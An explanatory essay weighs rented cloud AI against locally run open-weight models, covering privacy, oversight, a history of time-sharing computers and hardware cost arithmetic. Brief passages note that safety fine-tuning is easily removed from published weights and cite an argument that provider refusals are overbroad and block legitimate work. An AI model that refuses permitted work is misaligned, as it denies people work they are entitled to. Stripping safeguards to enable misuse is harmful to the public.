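# Rented cloud AI or local open-weight models: which better serves user autonomy and safety

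## Rented and local AI models: what differs and what is being judged

People mainly use large AI models either by sending requests to a company that runs the model in its data centres or by downloading a model and running it on their own computer. A company that rents out a model can see what its customers ask, refuse requests, change the model and close accounts. No company can do this to someone who runs a downloaded copy, or step in if that person uses it to cause harm. Debates about which way is better are usually about autonomy and safety, each of which covers several separate things.

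### Weights, inference and tokens

A language model consists mostly of numbers called weights. During training, a developer's computers process vast amounts of text and adjust the weights until the model predicts text well. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. The result is a set of files. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, a recent model from China, has 2.8 trillion parameters, which are the weights and a smaller group of similar numbers. Anyone who has the files and a large enough computer can run the model, and everyone else has to use it through someone who can.

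Inference means running a trained model to get an answer. The model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text, often part of a word. The computer uses the weights and the tokens of the request to calculate a probability for every token that could come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation, so an answer of 500 tokens takes roughly 500 rounds. Inference doesn't change the weights, so processing a medical letter doesn't train the model on it, although the company that runs the model may store the letter and train a later model on it.

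Cloud companies usually bill developers by the token, while chatbot users more often pay a subscription. In *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the programmer Willison (2026) reported that Moonshot charged $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. At those rates, a letter and a question totaling 1,000 tokens, with a 500-token answer, would cost 0.7 cents, of which 0.2 cents is for the input and 0.5 cents for the output.

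### One question, three arrangements

Suppose a patient gets a hospital letter, does not understand a line about kidney function, and pastes the whole letter into an AI application with a question.

If the application uses a closed model, the weights stay with the developer or hosts it has chosen, and the letter travels to their servers. Encryption protects the letter on the way, but the server has to decrypt it before the model can process it, so the provider can read it (some providers now offer servers with chips designed to prevent this). The provider's software can check the text and block it, and the model may decline to answer because the developer trained it to decline certain requests. The provider can also keep a record of both sides of the conversation. *Local AI Governance* (Sokhansanj, 2025) points out that this position lets companies monitor use, enforce limits and set prices.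 If the patient comes back a month later, the model may have changed, since the provider can alter it for all users at once. The provider can also close the account or retire the model, and the patient has no copy to use instead.

A hosted open-weight model is much the same for the patient. Its developer has published the weights, and a cloud company runs a copy and rents out access. The letter still goes to somebody else's server, where the host can read, filter and store it. The model's developer does not receive the letter unless the developer is also the host. A patient whose host closes the account can look for another company that runs the same weights. DeepSeek-R1, a large Chinese model, normally needs several data-centre servers, but Sokhansanj notes that these can be anywhere and need not be DeepSeek's own machines in China.

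With a local model, the letter never leaves the patient's computer. Blankvoort (2026), in *The benefits of open-source AI*, stresses that the user can verify this, whereas a cloud customer cannot easily verify a provider's promise of privacy. The local model may still decline the question, because it keeps the training it had when it was downloaded. The owner can undo that by fine-tuning, which is further training that changes how the model behaves. Bengio and colleagues find that such safeguards are much easier to remove once the weights are public. The model stays as it was on the day of the download until the owner replaces it. Its developer cannot recall it, and if someone discovers a dangerous flaw, the developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it.

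| | Closed model in the cloud | Hosted open-weight model | Local model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can read the letter? | The provider | The host | Whoever has access to the computer |
| Who can refuse the question? | The provider, through filters and training | The host, through filters; the developer, through training | The developer, through training, until the owner undoes it |
| Who can change the model? | The provider | The host, on its own servers | The owner |
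| Who can end access? | The provider | The host, for its own service only | No outside company |

Some users fall between the last two columns because they rent a server in a data centre and install the weights on it themselves. Like the owner of a local model, they choose the model version and decide whether to filter anything. But a cloud company owns the machine and can switch it off, so they can lose access just as other renters can.

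### Open-weight, open source and local

Bengio and colleagues sort the ways of sharing a model into seven levels. At the first, outsiders cannot use the model at all. At the second, people can use it only through one application, as with the image generator Midjourney v7. At the third, other software can call it over the network, as with Claude 4. At the fourth, customers can also fine-tune it while its weights stay with the provider, as with GPT-5. People usually call models at these first four levels closed. The fifth level is open-weight, meaning anyone can download the weights, as with Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek-R1. The sixth adds the training data and code with restrictions on use, as with BLOOM from the BigScience project, and the seventh has no such restrictions.

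Many people call any downloadable model open source. Bengio and colleagues consider "open-weight" more accurate for most of them, because the developers withhold the training code and data and often attach restrictive licences. The Open Source Initiative maintains the standard definition of open source software. Its *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* requires the weights, the code that prepared the data and trained the model, and all the training data that the developer may legally share. For data that nobody may share, such as patient records, it accepts a detailed description. Some critics want all the data released without exception. The Initiative replies that this would confine open source AI to a tiny niche and exclude it from fields like medicine. When volunteers tested existing models against the definition, OLMo and Pythia passed, while Llama 2 and Mixtral did not.

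The patient with the letter needs only the weights to run the model, keep it and adjust it. But neither she nor an expert acting for her can find out from the weights which medical texts the model learned from. The Open Source Initiative argues that without the code and data, auditors cannot trace where a bias entered a model, and outsiders can contribute little beyond superficial fine-tuning. Remiddi, who runs large models at home, makes a related point in *Local AI Is Not Enough* (2026), which argues that moving a model onto one's own hardware changes where inference happens, but not how the developer trained it or who decides what comes next.

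Some open-weight models, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, are too large for most people to run locally. On 23 October 2026 Willison was already using it through Moonshot's paid service, but the company had only promised to publish the weights by 4 November, so for nearly two weeks it was in practice a closed model. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that Moonshot then put the weights on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, under its own licence. From that day other companies could host the model, but very few individuals could, because its 2.8 trillion parameters need far more memory than a home computer has. Qwen3.6 35B A3B, one of the models Remiddi describes as fit for home hardware, has 35 billion parameters, one eightieth as many.

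The difference in size matters when comparing benchmark scores. Willison reported that the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave Kimi K3.1 Pro 55 points on its general index, against 58 for Claude Opus 5.5, the best closed model on the list at the time, and 53 for GPT-6 Astra. These scores are good evidence that people who rented open-weight models gave up little in quality that month, but they are of almost no use to a laptop owner, whose machine cannot run Kimi K3.1 Pro.

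### The parts of user autonomy

User autonomy here means four things that anyone can check: privacy, continuity of access, control over the model's behaviour, and the ability to leave a supplier. Bengio and colleagues define human autonomy more broadly, as the capacity to form one's own beliefs, values and goals and act on them without undue influence, but that is hard to measure when comparing two kinds of software.

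Privacy is a person's right to control how others access or process data about them. Hospitals have a strong reason to care about it, and Sokhansanj cites researchers who used local models to anonymise radiology reports so that no outside company received the originals. Continuity of access means that people can keep using the tool. Sokhansanj also covers a chatbot that helps people manage high blood pressure and can run offline, so it still works when the connection fails or a cloud company drops the service.

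Control over behaviour means the user can decide what the model does and how. A group that speaks a minority language can fine-tune an open-weight model for it without waiting for a large company to take an interest. Some closed providers also sell fine-tuning, within limits they set, so control is a matter of degree. The ability to leave matters when a supplier raises its prices. A clinic that rents an open-weight model can keep the same model and move to another host, while one that built its software around a closed model may have to switch to a different model and test everything again.

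A user can have some of these and lack others. The clinic with the hosted open-weight model can change hosts, but any new host can also read its patients' letters. The owner of a local model has privacy and a copy that nobody can withdraw, but still depends on a developer for the next version.

### The parts of safety

Safety has three parts, which differ in who needs protection and from whom.

One is protecting the user. A model may misread the patient's letter and confidently state a wrong dose, an error known as a hallucination. A cloud provider that learns of a recurring error can correct it for everyone the same day, but the owner of a local model has to hear about the correction and install it.

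Another is protecting other people from the user, for example from someone who wants instructions for a bomb. Developers and providers use safeguards to make a model or service refuse, detect or limit harmful use. Some refusals are trained into the weights, but filters, monitoring and account bans depend on the provider's servers and do not come with a download. How much harm a published model adds depends on what people could already do with search engines, textbooks and older models. Bengio and colleagues call this added harm the marginal risk. They warn that it is hard to estimate, and that a series of releases can increase risk greatly even if each adds an acceptable amount.

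The last is protection of the user and everyone else from abuse by providers or governments. Activists who plan a protest with a cloud model leave a record of their plans with a company, and a state may be able to obtain it. Sokhansanj counts this risk among the main reasons to run models locally. He also argues that providers' refusals, though meant to protect the public, are often too broad and block legitimate work such as education and political organising.

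### A log that serves both safety and exposure

In June 2025 OpenAI banned the ChatGPT account of an 18-year-old who killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, the following February. According to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026), the shooter opened a second account and kept using ChatGPT, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised because the company had not alerted the police about the first account. OpenAI's access to the conversations did not prevent the attack, but a provider without such access cannot act on conversations or report them.

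Those conversations also contain intimate material. The judge in the lawsuits over the shooting described a person who presented herself to ChatGPT as a minor struggling with her mental health. The judge nevertheless ordered the logs made public on 3 December 2026, against OpenAI's wishes, and allowed only narrow redactions, chiefly of advice on weapons and explosives. The victims' families and the provincial government are suing OpenAI for negligence, and the chatbot's answers are central to their case.

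OpenAI keeps the same kind of record for people who have done nothing wrong. In January 2026 a federal court in New York upheld orders requiring OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations to news organisations and others suing it over copyright. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) puts the total number of conversations OpenAI stores at tens of billions. OpenAI had an obvious interest in handing over less, but its objection (OpenAI, 2025) cited the news organisations' own estimate that 0.001% to 0.006% of conversations might relate to their articles, or 200 to 1,200 of the 20 million. The filing also said that people use ChatGPT to discuss their finances and ask about their immigration status.

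The court found that privacy was sufficiently protected because the sample was a small part of the store, OpenAI would remove identifying details, and a protective order limited what the recipients could do with the rest. If the patient's letter was in the sample, it went to the other side's legal teams without her name, and not to the public. That is a much smaller exposure than in the Tumbler Ridge case, though a rare diagnosis next to a date and a town can still identify someone. OpenAI could have prevented even that exposure by deleting conversations as soon as they ended, but it would then have had less information when it looked for users who were planning violence. If she and the shooter had both used local models, OpenAI would have had neither the letter nor the conversations about weapons.

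## Time-sharing computers, 1961 to 1985: what operators controlled and why users left

From the early 1960s, universities and then companies ran large central computers that many people used at once through terminals, mostly electric typewriters connected by telephone line. This arrangement, called time-sharing, let people rent time on computers they could not afford to own. It grew into a substantial industry that lasted until personal computers replaced it in the early 1980s. The operators had much of the power over their users that cloud AI providers have today. Whether AI users could also move to their own machines depends partly on why time-sharing users did.

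### How MIT shared one computer among thirty people

In the early 1960s a large scientific computer such as the IBM 7094 cost about $3.5 million. Programmers usually handed in a deck of punched cards, waited for the result, then corrected their mistakes and resubmitted it. IBM gave MIT generous terms on its computer, but MIT could use it for only one eight-hour shift a day. Some 40 other New England colleges had the second shift, and IBM kept the third. *The Compatible Time Sharing System (1961–1973)* (Walden and Van Vleck, 2011) reports that IBM used some of its time to work out yacht-racing handicaps, because the company's president raced yachts. When a request came in, the operators had to stop whatever was running and do that first.

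Fernando Corbató and two colleagues demonstrated the Compatible Time-Sharing System, or CTSS, at MIT in November 1961, and it went into regular service in 1963. The computer that ran it had one bank of memory for the supervisor, the program that controlled everything else, and another for the program of whichever user had the processor. After a short turn, a timer interrupted the user's program, and the supervisor copied it to a magnetic drum, then loaded and ran the next user's. Circuits kept each program inside its own part of memory, and if a program tried to operate a disk or tape directly, the processor returned control to the supervisor. Users noticed little of this, because they spent most of a session reading, typing and thinking.

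*The Computer Utility and the Community* (Fano, 1967) describes CTSS after several years of use. Robert Fano directed Project MAC, the MIT laboratory that ran one of the two CTSS machines. Each machine could serve about 30 people at once and usually answered a small request within a few seconds. Users logged in with a name, a problem number and a password, and the terminal stopped printing while they typed the password so that nobody could read it on the paper. CTSS recorded each person's computer time and disk space. The head of each research group divided the group's quota among its members, admitted new users and could change their passwords. Every day the system put a report on each member's usage into the group head's files, and the system manager got summaries. The reports covered only amounts of use, but anyone who could change a member's password could also log in as that member and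 read the files.

The operators also decided who could work when the machine was full. They reserved places for particular groups, and when the load stayed too high for too long, a program picked the unprotected user who had been logged in longest and gave that person three minutes to save and leave. Van Vleck, who wrote part of the login software, remembers that people hated it. Maurice Wilkes, a visiting computer scientist from Cambridge, then worked out that any warning would make the load swing up and down, because people used their last three minutes to do as much as they could.

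In return, users got backups, shared programs and shared files as well as processor time. CTSS backed up every new file soon after it was created. More than half of its hundred or so commands had started as programs that users wrote for themselves. Users could share a file with named colleagues, with everybody, or with everybody except one person. Fano found that Project MAC users had an average of 34 private files and 27 links to other people's files.

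### What happened to the passwords

CTSS kept everyone's password in one file, which leaked at least twice. By Van Vleck's account, on a Friday in 1966 one administrator was editing the password file while another was editing the login message. The editing program always gave its temporary file the same name, so the two files were swapped, and each person who logged in received a printout of all the passwords. A user named Bill Mathews noticed and deliberately crashed the machine with an instruction known to freeze it. Van Vleck spent several hours that evening changing passwords. Morris, who was using CTSS when it happened, dates the incident to the early 1960s in a paper with Ken Thompson (1979). He worried more about similar leaks that administrators would never notice.

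The other leak was a theft by Allan Scherr, a doctoral student who had about four hours of computer time per semester and needed far more for his simulations. He had permission to put measuring code into the operating system, which he used to reset his recorded usage to zero whenever he neared the limit. When the staff withdrew that permission, he submitted a punched card late one Friday night to have the password file printed, and took the printout from the cabinet early on Saturday. Scherr dates this to about spring 1962, which looks too early, since Project MAC began in 1963. He gave a copy to J. C. R. Licklider, the official whose agency paid for Project MAC, in exchange for immunity. Licklider used it to log in as Fano and leave taunting messages.

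Both cases were possible because a single file, controlled by the operators, gave access to every account. But one person could also repair the damage for everyone in an evening. Van Vleck credits the 1966 accident with the idea of storing passwords only in scrambled form, which later became standard practice.

### Why sharing paid

Dartmouth College in New Hampshire started its time-sharing system in May 1964 with room for three users at once. By 1972 it often had more than a hundred at once, and it served 50 colleges and high schools in seven states and Quebec. Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *Kiewit a Man Machine Success Story* counted 2,600 of the college's 3,250 undergraduates in 1971 as frequent users.

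This worked because people at terminals used little processor time. Dartmouth College's internal description, *DTSS -- The Dartmouth Time-Sharing System* (July 1972), reports that on a typical day people spent 1,000 hours at terminals and together used eight hours of processor time. That is 0.8%, or about 29 seconds per hour at a terminal. Most people used much less. An encyclopedia article, *Time sharing*, reports that about 75% of 3,197 users stayed for 30 minutes or less and used under four seconds of computer time, or about 0.2% of a half-hour session. A small number of heavy jobs raised the average. On one busy day, more than 1,000 of 19,503 jobs needed ten seconds or more each. Together they used at least 10,000 seconds, compared with 28,800 for all jobs on a typical day.

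A private machine of the same power for each of these people would have sat idle more than 99% of the time. Dartmouth put the rent of a large Honeywell computer for 160 simultaneous users at about $50,000 a month, or about $310 per place, and several people could share a place by using it at different hours. The college did not pay the full cost of developing the system, however, because General Electric contributed more than $3 million worth of equipment during a six-year joint project, according to Dartmouth's own history of the system. According to the same history, the system was available for 99.53% of scheduled hours in September 1972, so the worry that a central machine would often be out of action had little basis there.

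Companies also sold time-sharing. Those in the Computer History Museum's *ITCHP (Information Technology Corporate Histories Project) report by industry sector* started between 1964 and 1980 and usually offered software along with the machine time. Datapro's *All About Computer Time-Sharing Services* (1972) reported a high degree of satisfaction among the customers surveyed. The survey could not reach people who had already given up on time-sharing, but it suggests that resentment of the operators was not driving customers away in large numbers in 1972.

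### What people expected of the computer utility

Many writers of the 1960s expected computing to become a utility like electricity. In *The Computers of Tomorrow*, Martin Greenberger (1964) noted that three cents would keep a large light bulb burning all night or buy about 30,000 additions. He asked whether the new utilities should be regulated monopolies or competing companies. He expected them to need a great deal of capital, partly because computation can't be stored, so they would have to build for the busiest hour, and partly because their software would be enormous. He tentatively favoured a regulated monopoly. If private companies ran the industry instead, he expected one or two giant firms to dominate it.

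Fano was less sure about monopoly. Terminals could use existing telephone lines, so a second company in the same town would not have to build a second network, and companies could connect their systems much as banks clear each other's cheques. He wanted people to consider whether computer manufacturers should be allowed to also run the service and sell the programs.

Greenberger looked forward to researchers ordering studies from the utility's files, and he pointed out that the utility could earn money twice, by handling a sale and then by selling data about it. Fano, by contrast, thought that files on people's purchases and banking could amount to a description of their lives. He believed that a well-designed computer could protect privacy better than a paper office, but that private customers could not tell whether a given system was safe. He suggested that computer systems be certified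 and periodically inspected, like bridges.

In November 1966 the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telephone companies in the United States, opened an inquiry into how much regulation computer services needed. Paul Baran (1967), in *The Coming Computer Utility*, argued for professional licensing to protect privacy, for free exchange between systems, and for an end to rules that favoured big companies. Those rules let a large firm combine its own traffic on one expensive line but barred several small firms from sharing one. The economist Manley Irwin also discussed regulation in *The Computer Utility* (1967). In 1971 the Commission decided to leave data-processing services unregulated. Neither Baran's licences nor Fano's inspections became a general requirement for companies that held other people's files.

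### Were bigger computers really cheaper?

The case for a computer utility rested on economies of scale, which Lee Selwyn tested for in *Economies of Scale in Computer Use* (1970). Engineers' figures showed that large computers did more work per dollar, yet the vast majority of installed computers were small. Selwyn asked whether firms had learned from experience that larger computers weren't more economical. He analysed nearly 10,000 computers in 119 manufacturing industries using the survival technique, which infers the efficient size from what firms keep in use. The firms behaved as if there were significant economies of scale, and he found no sign that even the largest computers on the market were too big to be efficient.

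Selwyn listed obstacles that help explain why there were so many small computers, beginning with firms' desire to control their own computer, followed by the cost of converting programs and the difficulties of sharing. He also warned that sharing between organisations adds costs for telephone lines, extra software and administration, and that a utility would make sense only while these stayed below the savings from using a larger computer. His data came from firms' own installations, where most of those costs do not arise, so they are better evidence about large computers than about renting a share of one.

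By 1971 Harvard's computing centre had built up a deficit of $1.6 million over either five or seven years (Wyatt (1974), in *Toward Computer Networking*, gives both figures). Harvard returned its two main computers, which it had been renting, to the manufacturers and cut the centre's staff by 40%. It then bought time-sharing from First Data and ran its larger jobs on a machine at MIT. The MIT arrangement began as a partnership, but within a year MIT wanted a bigger computer and Harvard did not. MIT went ahead, and Harvard became a customer that had to pay a guaranteed minimum.

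The change saved money and gave Harvard a choice of suppliers. Wyatt calculated that for 13,758 jobs that had cost $109,302 in March 1973, Columbia would have charged $119,529 and Princeton $51,092, before the cost of communications. But Wyatt calls converting time-sharing programs from one make of computer to another "agonizingly complex", and some users complained that worthwhile programs had been lost because nobody had the money to convert them. Machine time and telephone lines made up only about half the cost of remote computing. The rest went on terminals, management and helping users.

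### Why users left

*Economic Perspectives on the History of the Computer Time-Sharing Industry, 1965-1985* (Campbell-Kelly and Garcia-Swartz, 2008) concludes that time-sharing was a major part of the computer services industry until the early 1980s, when the personal computer began to make it obsolete. According to the paper's statistical appendix, the number of computers shipped each year grew by about 20% annually from 1958 to 1964. After 1965, when commercial time-sharing began, growth fell to about 11%, allowing for changes in prices and in the economy. The slowdown is consistent with some organisations renting instead of buying, as Harvard did. Campbell-Kelly and Garcia-Swartz rightly say that it does not prove time-sharing was the cause, since the data cover only 21 years and much else was changing.

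Cheap hardware explains a great deal of the later move in the other direction. Suppose a central computer costs C a month and has n users, each of whom also costs s a month in telephone lines, terminals and administration. A small machine that is good enough for one user costs p. Sharing is cheaper as long as

C/n + s < p.

Falling chip prices reduce both C and p but have little effect on s. Once p drops below s, sharing costs more even if the central computer is free. In 1967 Baran wrote that computation was getting cheap so fast that communication had become the main limit on cost. Terminals and lines were then about 20% of the cost of running CTSS, and Fano expected them to eventually cost more than the computing itself in most cases. In August 1981 IBM announced its first personal computer at $1,565, or about $3,000 with a screen and a disk drive. Spread over three years, $3,000 is $83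 a month, with no hourly charge.

The wish for control is harder to measure. HNF, a computer museum in Germany, argues that technical progress alone does not explain the personal computer's success, and gives much of the credit to people who set out to build and use the kind of computer they wanted. Selwyn's small machines also suggest that control mattered. In the 1960s many firms were already paying more per calculation than they had to, and control was one of the things they got for the money. But firms wanted control as much in 1969 as in 1981, so that wish can't explain why time-sharing collapsed when it did. The price of a small computer did change between those years. Most likely, cheap hardware determined when users left and accounts for most of the move, while the wish for control made them leave sooner, and put up with more inconvenience, than cost alone would have justified.

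The companies that had sold shared machines did badly when users moved to personal computers. Hewlett-Packard, Digital, Wang and Xerox all released personal computers in the early 1980s, but according to *The IBM PC, Part 2* (2026), none came close to the success of IBM's. Langlois (2021), in *Disintermediation*, stresses entrepreneurship and decentralised learning in the new industry. A programmer could now sell software on a disk to anyone who owned the right machine, without needing an operator to install it first.

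### What the owners took on, and how control came back

People who bought a personal computer also became its administrators. They had to remember to back up their own files, which CTSS had done automatically. The operating system of the first IBM PC had no passwords and no barrier between programs, so any program could read or erase any file on the disk. When viruses began to spread on floppy disks in the 1980s, no central operator could clean every machine in an evening, the way Van Vleck had once changed every password. Problems could start on any of a company's personal computers, so many companies hired staff to manage the machines centrally again.

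Outside companies also regained influence. The owner of a personal computer could run any program, but most programs needed Microsoft's operating system, and in 1999 a US court found that Microsoft had monopoly power in the market for PC operating systems. From the late 1990s, web services moved many programs and files back onto other people's computers. Van Vleck wrote in 2011 that cloud companies might have to relearn some of Project MAC's hard lessons about security and community.

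In *Who Does That Server Really Serve?* (2010), Richard Stallman, who founded the free software movement, objected to any service that does a user's own computing on someone else's server. Users cannot inspect or change the program that does their work, and they have to send the operator their data, which Stallman compared to running spyware. He argued that publishing the program's source code would not help them, because the operator still chooses which version the server runs. He did not object to services for communicating with other people, which nobody can do alone. By his test, translating a private letter on a website is objectionable even if the company behaves perfectly.

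Jonathan Zittrain, a law professor at Harvard, worried more about devices that people own but a company continues to control. In *The Future of the Internet and How to Stop It* (2008) he called these tethered appliances. In one of his examples, a patent case, a court ordered EchoStar to disable the recording function of video recorders already in customers' homes, though an appeal put the order on hold. EchoStar could carry out such an order only because it had kept a connection to the machines. Zittrain valued the personal computer because anyone could write software for it without permission, but he thought this openness also let in so much malicious software that people would end up asking for locked devices. As one remedy, he discussed dividing a computer into a protected half for important work and an open half for experiments. Stallman's argument gives users little reason to accept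 any outside control, but if Zittrain is right, people who want to keep their machines open have a strong reason to take security seriously.

### Karpathy's comparison with the 1960s

In a June 2025 talk called *Software Is Changing (Again)*, OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy compared AI with computing in the 1960s. He said large models were still so expensive to run that they had to sit in data centres, where many people shared them over a network. The personal computing revolution had not yet happened for AI, he said, because it did not make economic sense, but he saw early signs of it in people who ran models on small Apple desktop computers.

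The comparison with cloud AI holds up well on cost, because users in both cases can share hardware. Dartmouth's students left the processor free for other people more than 99% of the time, and someone who chats with an AI model also spends most of the time reading and typing while the same chips answer others. The comparison also holds for what operators can see about users, though today's providers see more. CTSS tracked users' time and disk space, and its staff could access their files. A cloud AI provider receives the text of every question, often with the user's reason for asking it.

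The comparison between time-sharing and AI works much less well for what users could take with them when they left. At Dartmouth, undergraduates working part-time wrote most of the time-sharing system itself. People who moved from a shared computer to their own could write new programs there, or convert the old ones with as much trouble as Harvard had. A customer of a closed AI model can take away prompts and saved answers, but not the model, and nobody can write a replacement at home. Even the owner of a downloaded model depends on a very expensive training run that somebody else paid for. Cheaper home computers would let more people run such models, but wouldn't enable them to make one.

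This history is also of little help in understanding misuse. The threats Fano listed were vandalism, snooping in files and cheating on the accounts, all of which hurt other users or the operator. Few users could do the public much harm with a time-sharing terminal, so operators gave up very little power to protect the public when people moved to personal computers. Fano did notice the property that makes AI different. He wrote that a program can store a skill so that people can use it without learning it, and his example was an MIT student's program that solved integrals. A language model can do the same with hacking skills, which someone could use to break into a hospital's computers.

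## Running a model on one's own hardware: memory, speed, cost and actual use

A few lines of arithmetic are enough to check Karpathy's remark that home AI did not yet make economic sense. The size of a model and the speed of a computer's memory determine whether the computer can run the model and how fast. The prices of hardware, electricity and hosted models determine how much people have to use a local model before it becomes cheaper than renting. At late 2026 prices, most people would never use one that much, so those who run models at home usually need some other reason.

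### How much memory a model needs

To run at a useful speed, a model needs all its weights in fast memory. If it has P parameters and each takes b bits, the weights need

P × b / 8 bytes,

since a byte is eight bits. Developers commonly publish weights at 16 bits, and at that size 32 billion parameters need 64 GB. At 4 bits they need 16 GB. Nvidia's RTX 5090, the company's top graphics card for gamers, has 32 GB, so it can hold the 4-bit version but not the 16-bit one. The other 16 GB has to hold everything else. Most of that is intermediate results for the conversation so far, which the computer keeps so that it doesn't have to recalculate them for every token. They grow with the length of the conversation.

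Quantization means storing weights with fewer bits. A typical 4-bit method stores one scale for each small group of weights and rounds each weight to one of 16 multiples of that scale, because four bits can distinguish 16 values. If the scale is 0.1, a weight of 0.34 is rounded to 3 × 0.1, or 0.3, an error of 0.04. Storing a 16-bit scale for every 32 weights raises the total storage to 4.5 bits per weight, so the 32-billion-parameter model takes up 18 GB.

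Each error is small, but there are billions of them, and the file size doesn't show how much worse the model has become. *Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026) reports that volunteers on r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run models on their own computers, often published 4-bit and 8-bit versions of models without any standard test of their quality. In one case, other members pooled their own measurements at 8, 6, 5 and 4 bits. Someone who runs a 4-bit copy at home therefore can't assume that it would get the scores its developer published for the original. Cloud hosts also quantize models, which is one reason the same model can behave differently from host to host.

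Even when quantized, the largest models are too big for a home computer. A trillion parameters at 4 bits each take up 500 GB, which would require 16 RTX 5090s. Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 2.8 trillion parameters, would need 1,400 GB, or 44 cards. Apple's M5 Ultra chip comes with up to 512 GB of memory, according to *The Term "Local LLM" Bundles Two Markets into One*, an August 2026 blog post by someone who runs a model server at home. A trillion-parameter model at exactly 4 bits would leave 12 GB to spare, but the scaling factors stored with the quantized parameters would add more than 60 GB, so the model would not fit.

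### How fast it can run for one person

For each new token, the processor has to read the weights from memory again. If the memory delivers B bytes per second and each token requires R bytes of weights, one person can get at most

B / R tokens per second.

A dense 32-billion-parameter model at 4 bits has to read 16 GB from memory for each token it generates. Memory that delivers 1 TB per second therefore limits it to 1,000 / 16, or about 60 tokens a second. The RTX 5090's memory delivers 1,792 GB per second, which raises the limit to 112. Actual speeds are lower, because the processor also has to read intermediate results and do the calculations. Even 60 tokens a second is about ten times as fast as most people read, so chatting with such a model feels quick. But many models now write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer, so the wait can be a minute or more.

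Many of the largest open-weight models use a design called mixture of experts, which makes them faster but doesn't reduce the memory they need. Most of the weights belong to separate groups called experts, and a small component called the router picks a few experts for each token. Amazon's Ergo, which Raschka (2026) covers in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, has 1.1 trillion parameters but uses only 55 billion for any one token. At 4 bits, the processor reads 27.5 GB per token instead of 550 GB. With memory as fast as the M5 Ultra's, 1.2 TB per second, the maximum speed would be 44 tokens a second, compared with about two if Ergo used all its weights for every token. But the router may pick different experts for the next token, so the computer still has to keep all 550 GB in memory.

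The same design helps small models. *Local Models Within Reach* (2026), by a developer who builds data tools for AI agents, recommends Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which has 35 billion parameters but uses only three billion per token. At 4 bits the model needs 17.5 GB of memory, but the processor reads only 1.5 GB per token. With memory that can be read at 1 TB per second, this raises the maximum speed from 57 tokens per second to 667, although other work will keep the actual speed well below that. The developer concludes that active parameters matter, not total parameters. That is right for speed, but the total still determines how much memory a person has to buy.

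People who can wait for answers can run models larger than their computer's memory. In July 2026, *Colibrì proof-of-concept gains frontier-level 1.5-TB AI model* (Ferreira, 2026) described an experimental program that runs a 1.5 TB model on a computer with 25 GB of memory. Most of the weights then have to stay on disk, which slows the model down. A fast disk that Samsung plans to ship in laptops in 2027 reads 11.4 GB per second. By the speed formula, if the computer had to fetch all of Ergo's 27.5 GB from that disk for each token, one token would take 2.4 seconds and a 500-token answer 20 minutes. That might be fast enough for a report needed the next morning, but it is too slow for most conversations.

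### Why a shared server is cheaper per token

A processor running a model for one user spends nearly all its time waiting for memory. In the example with 1 TB per second of memory bandwidth, reading the weights takes 16 milliseconds. Computing one token takes about two operations per weight, or 64 billion in all. A chip that performs 100 trillion operations per second finishes them in 0.64 milliseconds and is idle for the rest of the 16 milliseconds.

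A server can use that idle time to serve other people. Once the processor has read a weight, it can apply that weight to the next token of many conversations before reading another. In this example, 25 people can share each reading before the calculations take as long as the reading. Together they get up to 1,560 tokens a second from a chip that could give one person 62, and each notices little difference in speed.

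Handling several requests at once also raises total speed on home hardware. The server in *The Term "Local LLM" Bundles Two Markets into One* has two RTX 5090s and runs Qwen3.8-27B, a model with 27 billion parameters. With eight requests at once, each got 141 tokens a second, or 1,128 in total. A single request at 4 bits could get no more than about 265 tokens a second, even if both cards worked on every token. However, a household rarely has eight requests at once unless it runs software agents in parallel.

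Sharing helps less with long conversations, because the processor must read each conversation's intermediate results separately. In a mixture-of-experts model, different people's tokens go to different experts, so a server needs many more users before one reading of an expert's weights serves several of them. Both limits favour large hosts, which have enough customers to fill their machines at most hours. The home server was busy for only 3.8 hours a day, even though its owner used it heavily for agents.

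### When a graphics card pays for itself

Let H be the price of the hardware, c the price of a hosted model per token, and e the cost of electricity per token at home. Buying becomes cheaper than renting after

H / (c − e) tokens.

Graphics cards became much more expensive in 2026. The RTX 5090 has a list price of about $2,000, but by September TechSpot's *A standard RTX 5090 now costs $5,090* (2026) put the US price of an ordinary model at two and a half times that. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 5090 stock returns to Newegg with 21 models* has since put the cheapest air-cooled cards at at least three times the list price, or about $6,000.

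The median price of hosted open-weight models in August 2026 was 53 cents per million tokens, averaged over input and output, compared with $3 for closed models. Household electricity in the United States cost 18.44 cents per kilowatt-hour. The two-card server drew about 500 watts when busy. The table applies these figures, all from the blog post on the two markets, to that server and to one person with a single card. For the single card, it assumes 100 tokens a second and the same 500 watts.

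| | One person, one card | Eight requests at once, two cards |
|---|---|---|
| Price of the cards | $6,000 | $12,000 |
| Total speed | 100 tokens a second | 1,128 tokens a second |
| Electricity per million tokens | 26 cents | 2 cents |
| Saving per million tokens | 27 cents | 51 cents |
| Tokens needed to break even | 22 billion | 24 billion |
| Time needed, running day and night | 7 years | 8 months |
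| Time needed at 3.8 hours a day | 44 years | 4 years |

The table leaves out the rest of the computer, repairs and the owner's time, which makes buying look better than it is. It also treats every token as output, which makes buying look worse than it is, because a computer processes a question much faster than it writes an answer. Neither changes the result for an ordinary user. Someone who reads and writes 50,000 tokens a day with a hosted open-weight model would pay less than $10 a year, and saving that amount would not recover the price of a $6,000 card. At the list price, the single card would still need more than two years of non-stop work to recover its price.

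Renting keeps getting cheaper, so waiting doesn't help the buyer. According to the same blog post, the price of mid-range models fell by 35.8% in the twelve months to August 2026. If the 53 cents fell at that rate for two more years, it would be 22 cents, less than the single user's electricity alone. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites research that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than the price of any earlier transformative technology. Better small models also make it cheaper to run a model at home, but the hosts can use the same models.

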